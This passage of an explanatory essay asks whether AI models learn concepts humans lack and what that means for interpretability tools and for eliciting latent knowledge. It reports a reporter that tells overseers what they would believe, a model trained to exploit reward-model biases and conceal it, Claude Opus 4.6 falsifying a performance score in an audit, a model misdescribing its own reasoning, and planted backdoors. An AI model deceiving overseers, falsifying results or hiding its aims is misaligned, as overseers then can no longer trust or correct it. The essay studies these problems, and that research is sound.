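By 2024 Yudkowsky's view was more nuanced, with the expected overlap between human and AI concepts depending on the kind of concept. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, had written *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* to locate their disagreement, and Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He expected noticeable overlap in concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find "distinct thoughts in there about electrons". He expected less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in reflective concepts, such as "easy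 to understand", whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. An AI with nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, though he could also imagine finding a match for this concept.

The distinction matters because he considers human values, and a system's willingness to accept correction, heavily reflective. Another commenter objected that a model needs a good representation of human values just to predict people. That seems right, and an interpretability researcher could look for that representation. But it would show how the model represents people, not which concepts it uses in its own plans.

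Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%. If an extreme version of it were true, he writes, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language might be too long to fit in the system. Interpretability would then yield "weak correlative heuristics" at best, and better tools would not help much. In that case, he expects the problem would grow as systems became more powerful.

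A commenter objected that a system that shared no concepts with people couldn't use their science. It couldn't learn about electrons from physics books, because it wouldn't understand the books, and it would have to redo centuries of slow experimental work. This is a strong objection to a total mismatch. But it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's 2024 position, which was roughly that a system would share some concepts with people, such as the concept of an electron, and differ from them elsewhere.

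### Which concepts are likeliest to change

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons why capable systems might move away from human concepts. First, there may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the human way may reflect people's needs and brains. Second, better concepts than the human ones may exist for a given task, in which case a system trained on that task will tend to learn them. Third, the world may be very unlike the human picture of it, so a system that models it more accurately will use different concepts.

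These pressures don't affect every concept equally. The essay considers it unlikely that concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, will become strange as systems improve, since there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts are less stable. People have replaced most of their fundamental physics since ancient Greece, and the essay expects a system past human level to start inventing its own mathematics and physics. The essay also discusses specialised concepts, such as "pawn", which nobody would invent without first having the game of chess. A capable system would presumably invent many of these for activities people have never thought about.

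The computation and effort that new concepts require give models a reason to keep using human ones. Classical mechanics is the sensible way to compute a cannonball's path, and a system that used quantum mechanics for it would waste computation. New concepts also take effort to find. However, a better concept often lets a system solve hard problems with little computation, and the essay predicts that these constraints will matter less as systems grow more capable.

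So the essay expects the largest gap in theoretical concepts, whereas Yudkowsky expects it in reflective concepts and allows some overlap in physics. They are partly talking about different things, since electrons are physics people have already worked out and the essay is concerned with physics they haven't. For safety, Yudkowsky's version is more worrying, because an overseer can often manage without understanding a system's theory of matter but needs to know what the system would count as deceiving someone.

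### A reporter that says what people would believe

If people can't find out what a model knows by inspecting it, they could try training it to tell them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why that might fail. The problem, usually called ELK, is how to get a model to report what it has worked out but does not output.

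In their example, an AI controls the many moving parts of a vault that holds a diamond. One component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search then tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people like. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the footage. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a good fake looks just as successful as one that stops the thief.

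The predictor has to represent the swap somewhere to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Nobody can supply correct answers for the cases people don't understand, so they imagine training the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

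Two different reporters would do perfectly on the easy cases, where people can tell what happened. The direct translator reads the predictor's internal state and restates it in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and reports that. If a clever theft leaves the footage looking normal, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

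The direct translator and the human simulator score equally well in training, because it uses only cases on which they agree. If people make labeling errors, the human simulator scores higher. Suppose people label 10,000 easy cases and get 100 wrong. The direct translator disagrees with 100 labels, while the human simulator reproduces every mistake and gets a perfect score. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks such a model for an important superintelligent insight. The model replies that all problems are the fault of the questioner's outgroup, because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

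None of this requires a concept that people lack, because people understand theft, fakes and cameras and are missing only a fact about this vault. A natural remedy is to have better-informed people label the data, so Christiano and colleagues imagine improving the labels step by step and look for a way each improvement could fail.

1. A person operates the vault, tampers with it in ways that would fool an observer, and labels the result. The reporter could then simulate a more careful observer, one who checks every trick that people are able to think of.
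2. AI assistants teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases. But training a network to predict something may be much cheaper than producing an explanation of it. A successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The predictor could then know things that no affordable assistant could teach.
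3. People adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions, with machine help in using it. The best model may contain nothing that means "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could predict the footage with it but could no longer say whether the diamond was there.

The third failure comes from a mismatch between the AI's ontology and a person's, so nobody can write a correct label. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a person's.

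### Why the gap is worst where ontologies differ

Training might still favor the direct translator for another reason, such as simplicity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator only has to find a few human concepts in the predictor. If the predictor represents things much as people do, the direct translator is probably simpler.

The direct translator's complexity depends on the distance between the predictor's ontology and ours, while the human simulator's depends only on the people it simulates. If the predictor tracks atoms and someone asks how many people are in the room, the direct translator has to get from atoms to molecules, then to bodies, then to people. Each further layer makes the direct translator more complex but not the human simulator. Past some distance the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and a preference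 for simplicity then picks the wrong reporter. If that distance grows with capability, this method of getting honest answers would work on early systems and fail on later ones.

Christiano and colleagues found more promise in penalising computing time. The direct translator can reuse work the predictor has done, whereas the human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning afresh for each question. They couldn't show that this advantage would be large enough, and left the question for further research. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator seems to ignore that state. A human simulator could get round this by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the footage.

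They describe three kinds of mismatch. An AI might model the world using more basic physics than people do. They find this picture useful but don't consider it likely. An AI might also use higher-level principles, such as predicting society from laws about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI divides the world up in a way that is neither higher-level nor lower-level than the human way and may not look like a set of concepts at all.

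Christiano and colleagues rejected a training strategy as soon as they could describe one plausible world in which it failed. That standard is reasonable when the stakes are high, but it limits what their argument shows. The argument establishes that good answers to checkable questions don't guarantee honest answers to others, but not that real models have alien ontologies. They allowed that language models might mostly use human concepts, and they did not know whether the mismatch between human and model concepts made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

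*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) later used probes to look for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when its output is misleading. Probes learn from labelled examples, so the same ambiguity arises. If people would believe every example they labelled true, the labels can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects what people would believe.

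### Familiar words for unfamiliar things

Automated labelling partly resembles the human simulator, because a label reflects how a person would interpret the passages that activate a feature, and that interpretation may not match what the feature represents in the model.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this error is common. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single neuron in a language model whose activity tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues think the important question is how the neuron differs from what people mean by sentiment. It presumably differs in systematic ways, but the label gives readers little reason to look for them. Two people may also mean slightly different things by "sentiment", but they expect a much larger difference between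 a person and a machine. They suspect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would differ on close inspection.

Hewitt and colleagues blame confirmation bias, arguing that researchers enjoy finding human-like things in networks and so stop at the first familiar word that fits. They suggest that if the field had really found models' concept of safety, the safety teams at AI companies would be using it instead of, or alongside, collecting better training data. They propose coining new words for machine concepts.

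They respond to the argument that scaling will make models' concepts more human by saying that the gap only seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance. They expect it to widen again beyond that level, because people "do not yet know how to do what we can't". But superhuman ability does not necessarily require new concepts, since a pocket calculator multiplies far better than any person and uses no concept that people lack.

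Hewitt and colleagues' main example is Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. They suggest that AlphaGo had some general concept behind the move that people have yet to understand. They may be right, but AlphaGo also searched through many possible continuations before each move, and it could have found Move 37 by looking further ahead along familiar lines of play. The move alone isn't enough to tell whether AlphaGo used a new concept or just searched further.

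Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, so their paper isn't evidence for that claim. Their warning about labels doesn't depend on this assumption. It is consistent with the "don't stop" feature that Gao and colleagues described, whose label scored well despite being too broad.

### Features without concepts, knowledge without features

In 2024 Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was giving his own opinion, questioned two assumptions researchers make when they train sparse autoencoders. They assume that a model stores the features it computes with as directions, and they tend to assume that a person could understand each direction on its own. Smith pointed out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. A model's features could all be neatly separable even if many matched no human concept.

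His example is the counter in a program loop. A program that repeats a step ten times has to track how many times it has done so. The counter is a distinct variable with a clear job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had a feature like this, someone reading the passages that activated it would probably see no pattern. They could understand the feature only by working out the procedure it belonged to, but they could then describe it in one sentence.

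So a feature that no labeller can explain may still be an ordinary one used internally in the model's computation. Unreadable features are therefore weaker evidence of alien concepts than they appear to be, and describing features one at a time will miss some important ones.

Smith also argued that a model may know something without having any feature for it. He drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. A chess player might consult an internal statement of how knights move, or might instead have a collection of habits that together always produce legal knight moves, even though the rule isn't written down anywhere. Similarly, suppose AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep came out better. The preference exists somewhere in the program as a number, but the reasons for it exist only in the search as a whole.

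The same could be true of goals. Many animals behave in ways that maximise their number of surviving descendants without representing that aim. If a model pursued a harmful goal in this way, a researcher could read every entry in a complete dictionary and not find that goal.

Smith accepted that models represent many things as directions, and he considered sparse autoencoders useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour. But he doubted that anybody could certify a model as safe by going through a list of its features. He also said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so the AlphaZero case shows that knowledge can be tacit, but not how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. Tacit knowledge also needn't involve concepts people lack. For example, "this animal acts so as to leave descendants" is clear to us, even though no part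 of the animal represents it.

### Strange reasoning with familiar concepts

A model can also be hard to follow because it combines ordinary concepts in an unexpected way. Addition gives two good examples, because people know the right answers and can check the method.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer on modular addition that wraps around at 113. After working through the network's weights, they found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles using identities from school trigonometry:

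cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w sets how far round the circle each step goes. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. 7 o'clock becomes 210 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. This is correct because 9 + 7 = 16, which is 4 more than 12.

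The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and less for any other. With 113 positions and one slow clock hand, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1, so the network uses several hands that turn at different speeds. A hand that moves 41 positions at every step gives that same wrong answer a score of −0.65. When the scores from all the hands are added, the correct answer has clearly the highest total.

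People wouldn't add this way on paper, but a secondary-school student who knew the identities could follow every step, and the method uses no new concepts.

Anthropic's researchers found something similar in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model runs two pathways in parallel, one that estimates the rough size of the total and one that works out the last digit exactly. If the first narrows the total to between 88 and 97 and the second fixes the last digit as 5, the answer must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is how a person would explain it but not what the graph showed. The mistake resembles the human simulator's, although the model needn't have been concealing anything.

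Understanding a model's unfamiliar reasoning takes different work from understanding its unfamiliar concepts. Circuit tracing suits unfamiliar reasoning because it lays out the steps, and once someone has seen the steps of the clock method, there is nothing left to learn. With an unfamiliar concept, the steps would still refer to something the reader doesn't have. Studies that count both as proof that models "think differently" overstate the case for unfamiliar concepts.

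These examples are also about as easy as they could be. Nanda already knew trigonometry and recognised it when he saw sines and cosines. In a task that no person can do, researchers might have no idea what to look for, even if the model were only combining familiar concepts.

### Not yet known and unknowable

Yudkowsky compares people who would face a superhuman model's concepts to thirteenth-century readers who are sent the design of an air conditioner. They could study it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they didn't know. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the similar example of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and can't explain to the people there how any of it works.

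Both examples show how far a concept can be from what people already know. With a few years of lessons, a bright person from the thirteenth century could learn why a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands. Human brains have changed little since then, while the stock of human concepts has grown enormously, so people at any given time have been able to learn far more than they knew. The absence of a concept from human thought today is therefore only weak evidence that people couldn't learn it.

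Teaching must have some limits, since no amount of it will get a dog to understand entropy. Optimists have to claim that people have passed a threshold that dogs have not, which is roughly the conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism.

Christiano and colleagues worry about training, but they are fairly hopeful about what people could work out themselves. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program. Working out its rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. But if people had the program and could watch it produce a video of themselves walking about, they might find which parts represent everyday things in only a few years, because the right match would "click into place". Christiano and colleagues also wanted to explain how people would know that a match was correct for any program they were given, but they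 couldn't.

People may also lack some concepts because they are too long to hold in mind, even if every part is familiar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, which means replacing many observations with something shorter that reproduces them, as one equation does for a pendulum's positions. Some useful rules may not compress. For example, a rule that depends on 20 yes-or-no properties and follows no simpler pattern has to be written out as a table of 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. A large network can store that many entries. A person can look up any row and get the right answer, but could hardly claim to understand the rule.

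A theorem from algorithmic information theory gives some reason for optimism. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest descriptions of a given thing differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. So if a person learned a machine's whole vocabulary, they could express its further thoughts about as briefly as the machine does. But the theorem doesn't limit the translator's length, so the translator might be too long for a person to remember.

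In practice, people may lack the time to learn a system's concepts even if they have the memory for them. Suppose a system's plan relies on 30 machine concepts, each of which takes a 200-page textbook to learn. A student might read those 6,000 pages over the course of a degree, but an official who has to approve the plan by tomorrow can't, so it makes no difference to the official whether the concepts are learnable. Much of what Yudkowsky fears follows from concepts that are merely slow to learn, so long as systems acquire them faster than people do.

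### What could show that a concept is alien

Smith's loop counter, poor dictionaries and poor lessons are ordinary reasons why nobody can describe a feature that matters to a model. A convincing case for an alien concept would have to rule out all three.

The feature would have to be real, so dictionaries trained separately on the same model should all contain it. Suppressing it should remove an advantage the model has over people. Researchers would then have to try to teach the concept to specialists and fail. That failure would be much stronger evidence if the same teachers, using the same methods, succeeded with other concepts from the same model that were about as complicated. Researchers could also track the specialists' scores as they practiced. A slow rise would suggest that they needed more time, and no rise would suggest that people may be unable to learn the concept.

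The comparison with other concepts matters because success in teaching similar ones makes it unlikely that a shared flaw, such as a dictionary that merged two concepts, caused every failure. To use made-up numbers, suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that a concept is alien and thinks each attempt to teach a learnable concept succeeds 60% of the time. If the concept is learnable, there is only about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) that five independent attempts all fail, so five failures raise the belief that it is alien to about 92%. But if there is also a 30% chance that a shared flaw would make every attempt fail, five failures raise the belief only to about 27%.

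Even a clean result of this kind would apply only to the learners and lessons studied. Someone might later find a better explanation, and mathematics could not rule this out by proving that a concept has no explanation short enough for a person. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that, beyond a certain length, no consistent formal system can prove of a particular object that it has no shorter description, although most long objects have none.

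The claim that a concept is alien can therefore be refuted, if one person learns the concept and uses it on new problems, but it can never quite be proven. Pessimists can still reject the burden of proof. Someone who wants to deploy a powerful system on the grounds that it is interpretable is also claiming that people understand the parts of it that matter, and that claim can be tested without first settling what people could learn in principle.

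## The case that machines or new words can close the gap

Olah's curve and Yudkowsky's air conditioner both describe people trying to understand a machine's concepts with little help. Some researchers propose changing who does this work or how they do it. An AI system might interpret the model for people, or another model might translate its activations into ordinary language. The model might teach people its concepts, perhaps with new words for them. Or a computer might use an explanation that no person reads.

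A problem for all these proposals is that someone who can't grasp a concept can't tell whether an explanation of it is right by reading it. Some checking is still possible, as a puzzle from cryptography shows. A colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend would have to guess, and twenty correct answers in a row would happen about once in a million attempts. So the man can become nearly certain that the balls differ in a way his friend can see. He still doesn't know what red looks like, or whether his friend told the truth about which ball is red.

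### An AI in the interpreter's chair

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suggested that the downturn in the curve was "just an artifact of using a human overseer", and that with an "amplified overseer" interpretability might keep rising or level off somewhere high. An amplified overseer is roughly a person who combines the answers of AI assistants working on parts of a hard question. If a model used a concept that takes a person years to learn, an assistant about as capable as the model might learn it quickly and tell the person what follows from it.

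Hubinger also suggested that such an overseer could study only the concepts that are new or altered in each successive version of a model during training. Developers could find these with model diffing, a way to compare two models and pick out the concepts that differ, which Olah's team was working on. Hubinger thought developers could also reward a model for being transparent to the overseer. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that a model trained to look right in an interface may learn to fool the people using it.

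Seven years later, AI agents can do some of an interpreter's work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which Hubinger co-wrote, describes a test of one such agent at Anthropic. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately corrupted for an earlier study. They had trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a bias toward recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

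With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but it missed the idea that connected them, and its success rate did not reliably improve. With a tool that describes activations in words, the agent could find the connecting idea without seeing any of the training data, which agents in earlier work had depended on. In a typical success, it got the model to show one of the biases and then found descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models. The tool did not help much in finding more of the individual biases, and descriptions from a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

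The researchers could mark the agent's reports because they knew the secret, which any reader can understand. If the agent had reported that the model relied on a concept no person has, they would have had nothing to mark the report against. They could still have tested the agent's predictions, such as which tasks the model would fail if they suppressed a certain feature, and they could have questioned several agents separately and compared the answers. But agents trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and an agent can predict an effect correctly while misdescribing its cause. Anyone who relies on an amplified overseer therefore depends on the assistants' honesty about things that people can't check, and how to ensure that honesty is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

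### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can train a model to describe activations by asking it questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might tell one model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train a second model to use only those activations to answer questions about what the first is doing. Researchers call the second model an activation oracle.

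Because the method needs known answers, it can train oracles only on a narrow range of cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found their own oracles unreliable, though their minimal training recipe probably made them less reliable. Simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up story about memorable brand names.

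Their natural-language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that a few short paragraphs take the place of the list of active features. A copy of the model, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R, a second copy cut off at the layer that h came from, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes this error as small as possible:

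L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where V wrote z from h

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and this training typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor reconstruct the activation accurately, which raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

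The most convincing result came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and before the prompt contained a plausible clue. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples, which confirmed the guess without relying on the descriptions.

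The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements were right more often when they described the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single statement was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based these findings on statements about the input text, which can be checked against the text. They apply the same rules of thumb to statements about the model's thinking, which can't be checked this way, and they point out that their measurements don't cover that case.

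A machine concept would create a further difficulty. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model, so it probably shares the model's concepts and might need only a phrase that means little to a person. Training doesn't require the words to mean the same thing to the reconstructor as to a person, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers tested the finished versions for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only a little, so the descriptions work mostly through their ordinary meaning. But a person may still not understand that meaning, just as someone without the training can't follow an advanced mathematics paper in any language.

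The score is also insensitive to small omissions. If a machine concept accounts for 2% of the variance, a description that leaves it out could still score 0.98. At scores of 0.6 to 0.8, the unexplained variance could include many such concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model can't express it in language at all. They give the example of a model with a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour), which may be unable to name the trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it.

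### What a readout in words leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's activity it could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. They first computed, for each layer,

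J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which records how a small change in that layer's activations h changes the final layer's activations h_final. They averaged over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts, so that J reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say, not what it does in one context. Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, gives a ranked list of words. They call this the Jacobian lens.

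When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6, so the lens shows a step the model uses.

Gurnee and colleagues define the verbalizable part of a model's representation as whatever a sparse combination of word directions, usually no more than 25, can express. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. They then split the model's full representation of single concepts into a verbalizable part, which typically held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one concept for another through the verbalizable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally strong swap through the remainder.

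Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that deleting the verbalizable part reduced the model's performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero. The model still wrote fluently, judged whether texts were positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the verbalizable part while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish.

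This is fairly encouraging for safety. A model that plans several steps ahead probably has to use the part that people can read. When Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during its audit, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

The evidence is less encouraging for superhuman concepts. The model has had enormous practice at continuing Spanish text, and it does so without using the verbalizable part. A superhuman skill that came from similar practice might work the same way, as a strong chess player can sense that a position is bad before being able to say why. A readout would then show the model's conclusion but not the knowledge behind it. A readout can even miss an ordinary concept that has a name. The model correctly predicted an adjective as the next word of a passage, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked which part of speech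 came next.

The lens also has only one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept with no word can appear only as the nearest words. When the model reads a protein's raw sequence, the lens shows the name of the protein's function, a term biologists already use. If the model worked out the function from a pattern biologists have never noticed, the lens would have no word for that pattern. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the single-token limit and have extended the method to some phrases, but this helps only if the concept can be described briefly in existing words.

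The natural-language autoencoder's scores of 0.6 to 0.8 don't contradict a verbalizable part of under 10%, because the two figures measure different things. The reconstructor contains the model's own earlier layers, so from a description of the text it can probably repeat much of the automatic processing that the text would cause. It could then rebuild parts of an activation that the description doesn't mention. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model could put most of its processing into words.

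Swapping directions is a stronger check than reading a list, but it works best when people know what the swap should do. Researchers can check a swap involving ants because anyone can look up how many legs an ant has. If they exchanged one machine concept for another, they could see that the answer changed and measure whether the model got better or worse at the task, but they couldn't tell whether the answer changed in the right way. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model, though this doesn't address concepts without words.

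### Teaching the person

A person who learns a machine concept can judge it for themselves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models do the teaching. The model talks with the person over many turns, keeps track of what they know and have misunderstood, and offers explanations they haven't asked for. Meanwhile, the person gets better at predicting the model.

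Their main example is a hypothetical language model with AlphaZero's skill at chess, teaching a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. The model introduces a concept under a made-up name, sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and adjusts the next lesson to the player's mistakes. The design borrows from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can manage only with guidance.

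Kim and colleagues suggest testing the player on positions that were not in the lessons. The player says whether the concept applies to each position, and the researchers compare those answers with the correct ones. If the concept applies to half of 40 new positions, someone who is guessing would get 30 or more right only about once in a thousand attempts. The balance matters because if the concept applied to only one position in ten, a player who had learned nothing could be right 90% of the time by always answering "no".

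This is a good test of understanding, but if f is the model's own answer to whether the concept applies, the player may be learning a simplified account that the model gives in both the lesson and the test. Taking f from the model's internals, such as whether a certain feature is active, removes this problem. Where nobody can compute f, Kim and colleagues would measure something practical, such as whether the player's chess rating rises. That is weaker evidence because ratings also rise with practice, so the study would need a comparison group that received ordinary lessons.

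Kim and colleagues report no experiment. The closest evidence is that grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, but researchers designed the lessons, and AlphaZero didn't explain the concepts itself. Language models may not be good at teaching people how they work. Kim and colleagues say that models have little understanding of why they behave as they do, which fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, where it describes the schoolbook method rather than the one it uses. Kim and colleagues also accept that their approach suits cooperative models and may fail with a deceptive one. For deceptive models, they suggest asking questions while researchers alter the model's internals, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. The model would then have to keep a false explanation consistent with evidence it doesn't control.

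If a concept is beyond people, teaching it will fail, but the failure would be visible because the student would do no better than chance on the new cases. A reader given a translation into words could follow every sentence, feel satisfied and still miss the concept.

### New words for machine concepts

Kim also worked with Hewitt and colleagues on a way to give people and models shared words for such concepts. They add a new word to a model's vocabulary, freeze all the model's existing weights, and train only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. The training data are prompts that contain the word, each with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training continues until the model is more likely to give the responses that show the concept. When the word isn't used, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

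Two of their three demonstrations taught human concepts to Gemma, an open model. One new word meant keeping to a requested length. The original model never met long length requirements on the test prompts, and the model met them much more often with the new word. Another word meant "different from last time". When the researchers asked the original model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses. Random guessing has a 69% chance within ten. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

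Only the remaining demonstration was meant to convey a machine's concept to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them out of 5, and the training pairs consisted of the highest- and lowest-scored responses. The new word therefore stood for whatever Gemma scores highly. When the prompt asked for an extremely "good" response, Gemma scored the responses 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when the prompt asked for the opposite. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for a "good" one and refused to give any recipe when asked for an extremely "not good" one.

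Gemma's scores show that the word captures something Gemma responds to consistently, much as the colour-blind man learns that the balls differ. Readers can guess from examples that Gemma scores rich language high and refusals low, but the demonstration didn't test whether anyone could predict its scores. Hewitt and colleagues say that referring to a concept doesn't mean understanding it, and that a new word helps only if the concept is just outside what people already know.

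A word is still more useful than a feature's index number, because people can combine it with other words. Someone could ask for responses that are "good" in Gemma's sense but short, and see whether that works. The main limitation is that training a word requires pairs of responses that differ in the right concept. These pairs are easy to get when the concept is the model's own scoring. For a concept that nobody has noticed, researchers would first have to find examples, perhaps from the passages that activate an unexplained SAE feature. If the SAE's dictionary is poor, the new word would not pick out a clear concept.

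### Explanations that nobody has to understand

The Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, has looked for explanations that a computer can use without a person having to follow them. A mathematical proof about a large neural network would probably be far too long to find, so Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a less certain alternative, the heuristic estimator, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). It takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, which new arguments can change.

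Their starting assumption is that two quantities are unrelated until an argument shows otherwise, so that the average of their product equals the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal conditions, A and B, hold at once, and each holds on one input in 100,000. Without further information, the estimated chance of dangerous behaviour is one in ten billion per input. Testing the model on 10,000 random inputs would probably not reveal the behaviour. But if someone gives an argument, which a computer can verify from the weights, that half the inputs that trigger A also trigger B, the estimate rises to one in 200,000. Nobody has to know what A and B represent, so they could be concepts that humans lack.

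The approach could also detect when a familiar result has an unusual cause. In the vault example, the computer would have an explanation of why the predicted footage normally shows the diamond, and it would check whether that explanation still accounts for the footage under each new plan. If a plan produced normal-looking footage in some other way, the computer would flag it, even if no one could say what that way was.

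This approach most directly addresses the problem of checking an explanation that nobody can grasp, because researchers check a number instead of the concept. They could compare the estimates with real frequencies for events common enough to count, and then rely on the method for rarer ones. However, a suitable estimator may not exist. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a sensible estimator should have and knew of no candidate with all of them. The estimator must use good arguments without letting bad ones distort its estimates, and someone could also bias it by supplying only the arguments that make a model look safe.

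Experiments so far address modest parts of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tested ways to estimate how often small transformers produce outputs too rare to find by random sampling. One group of methods searched for inputs that cause the rare output, and another fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated it. Both did better than random sampling, but searching for inputs did best, and it requires no explanation of the model.

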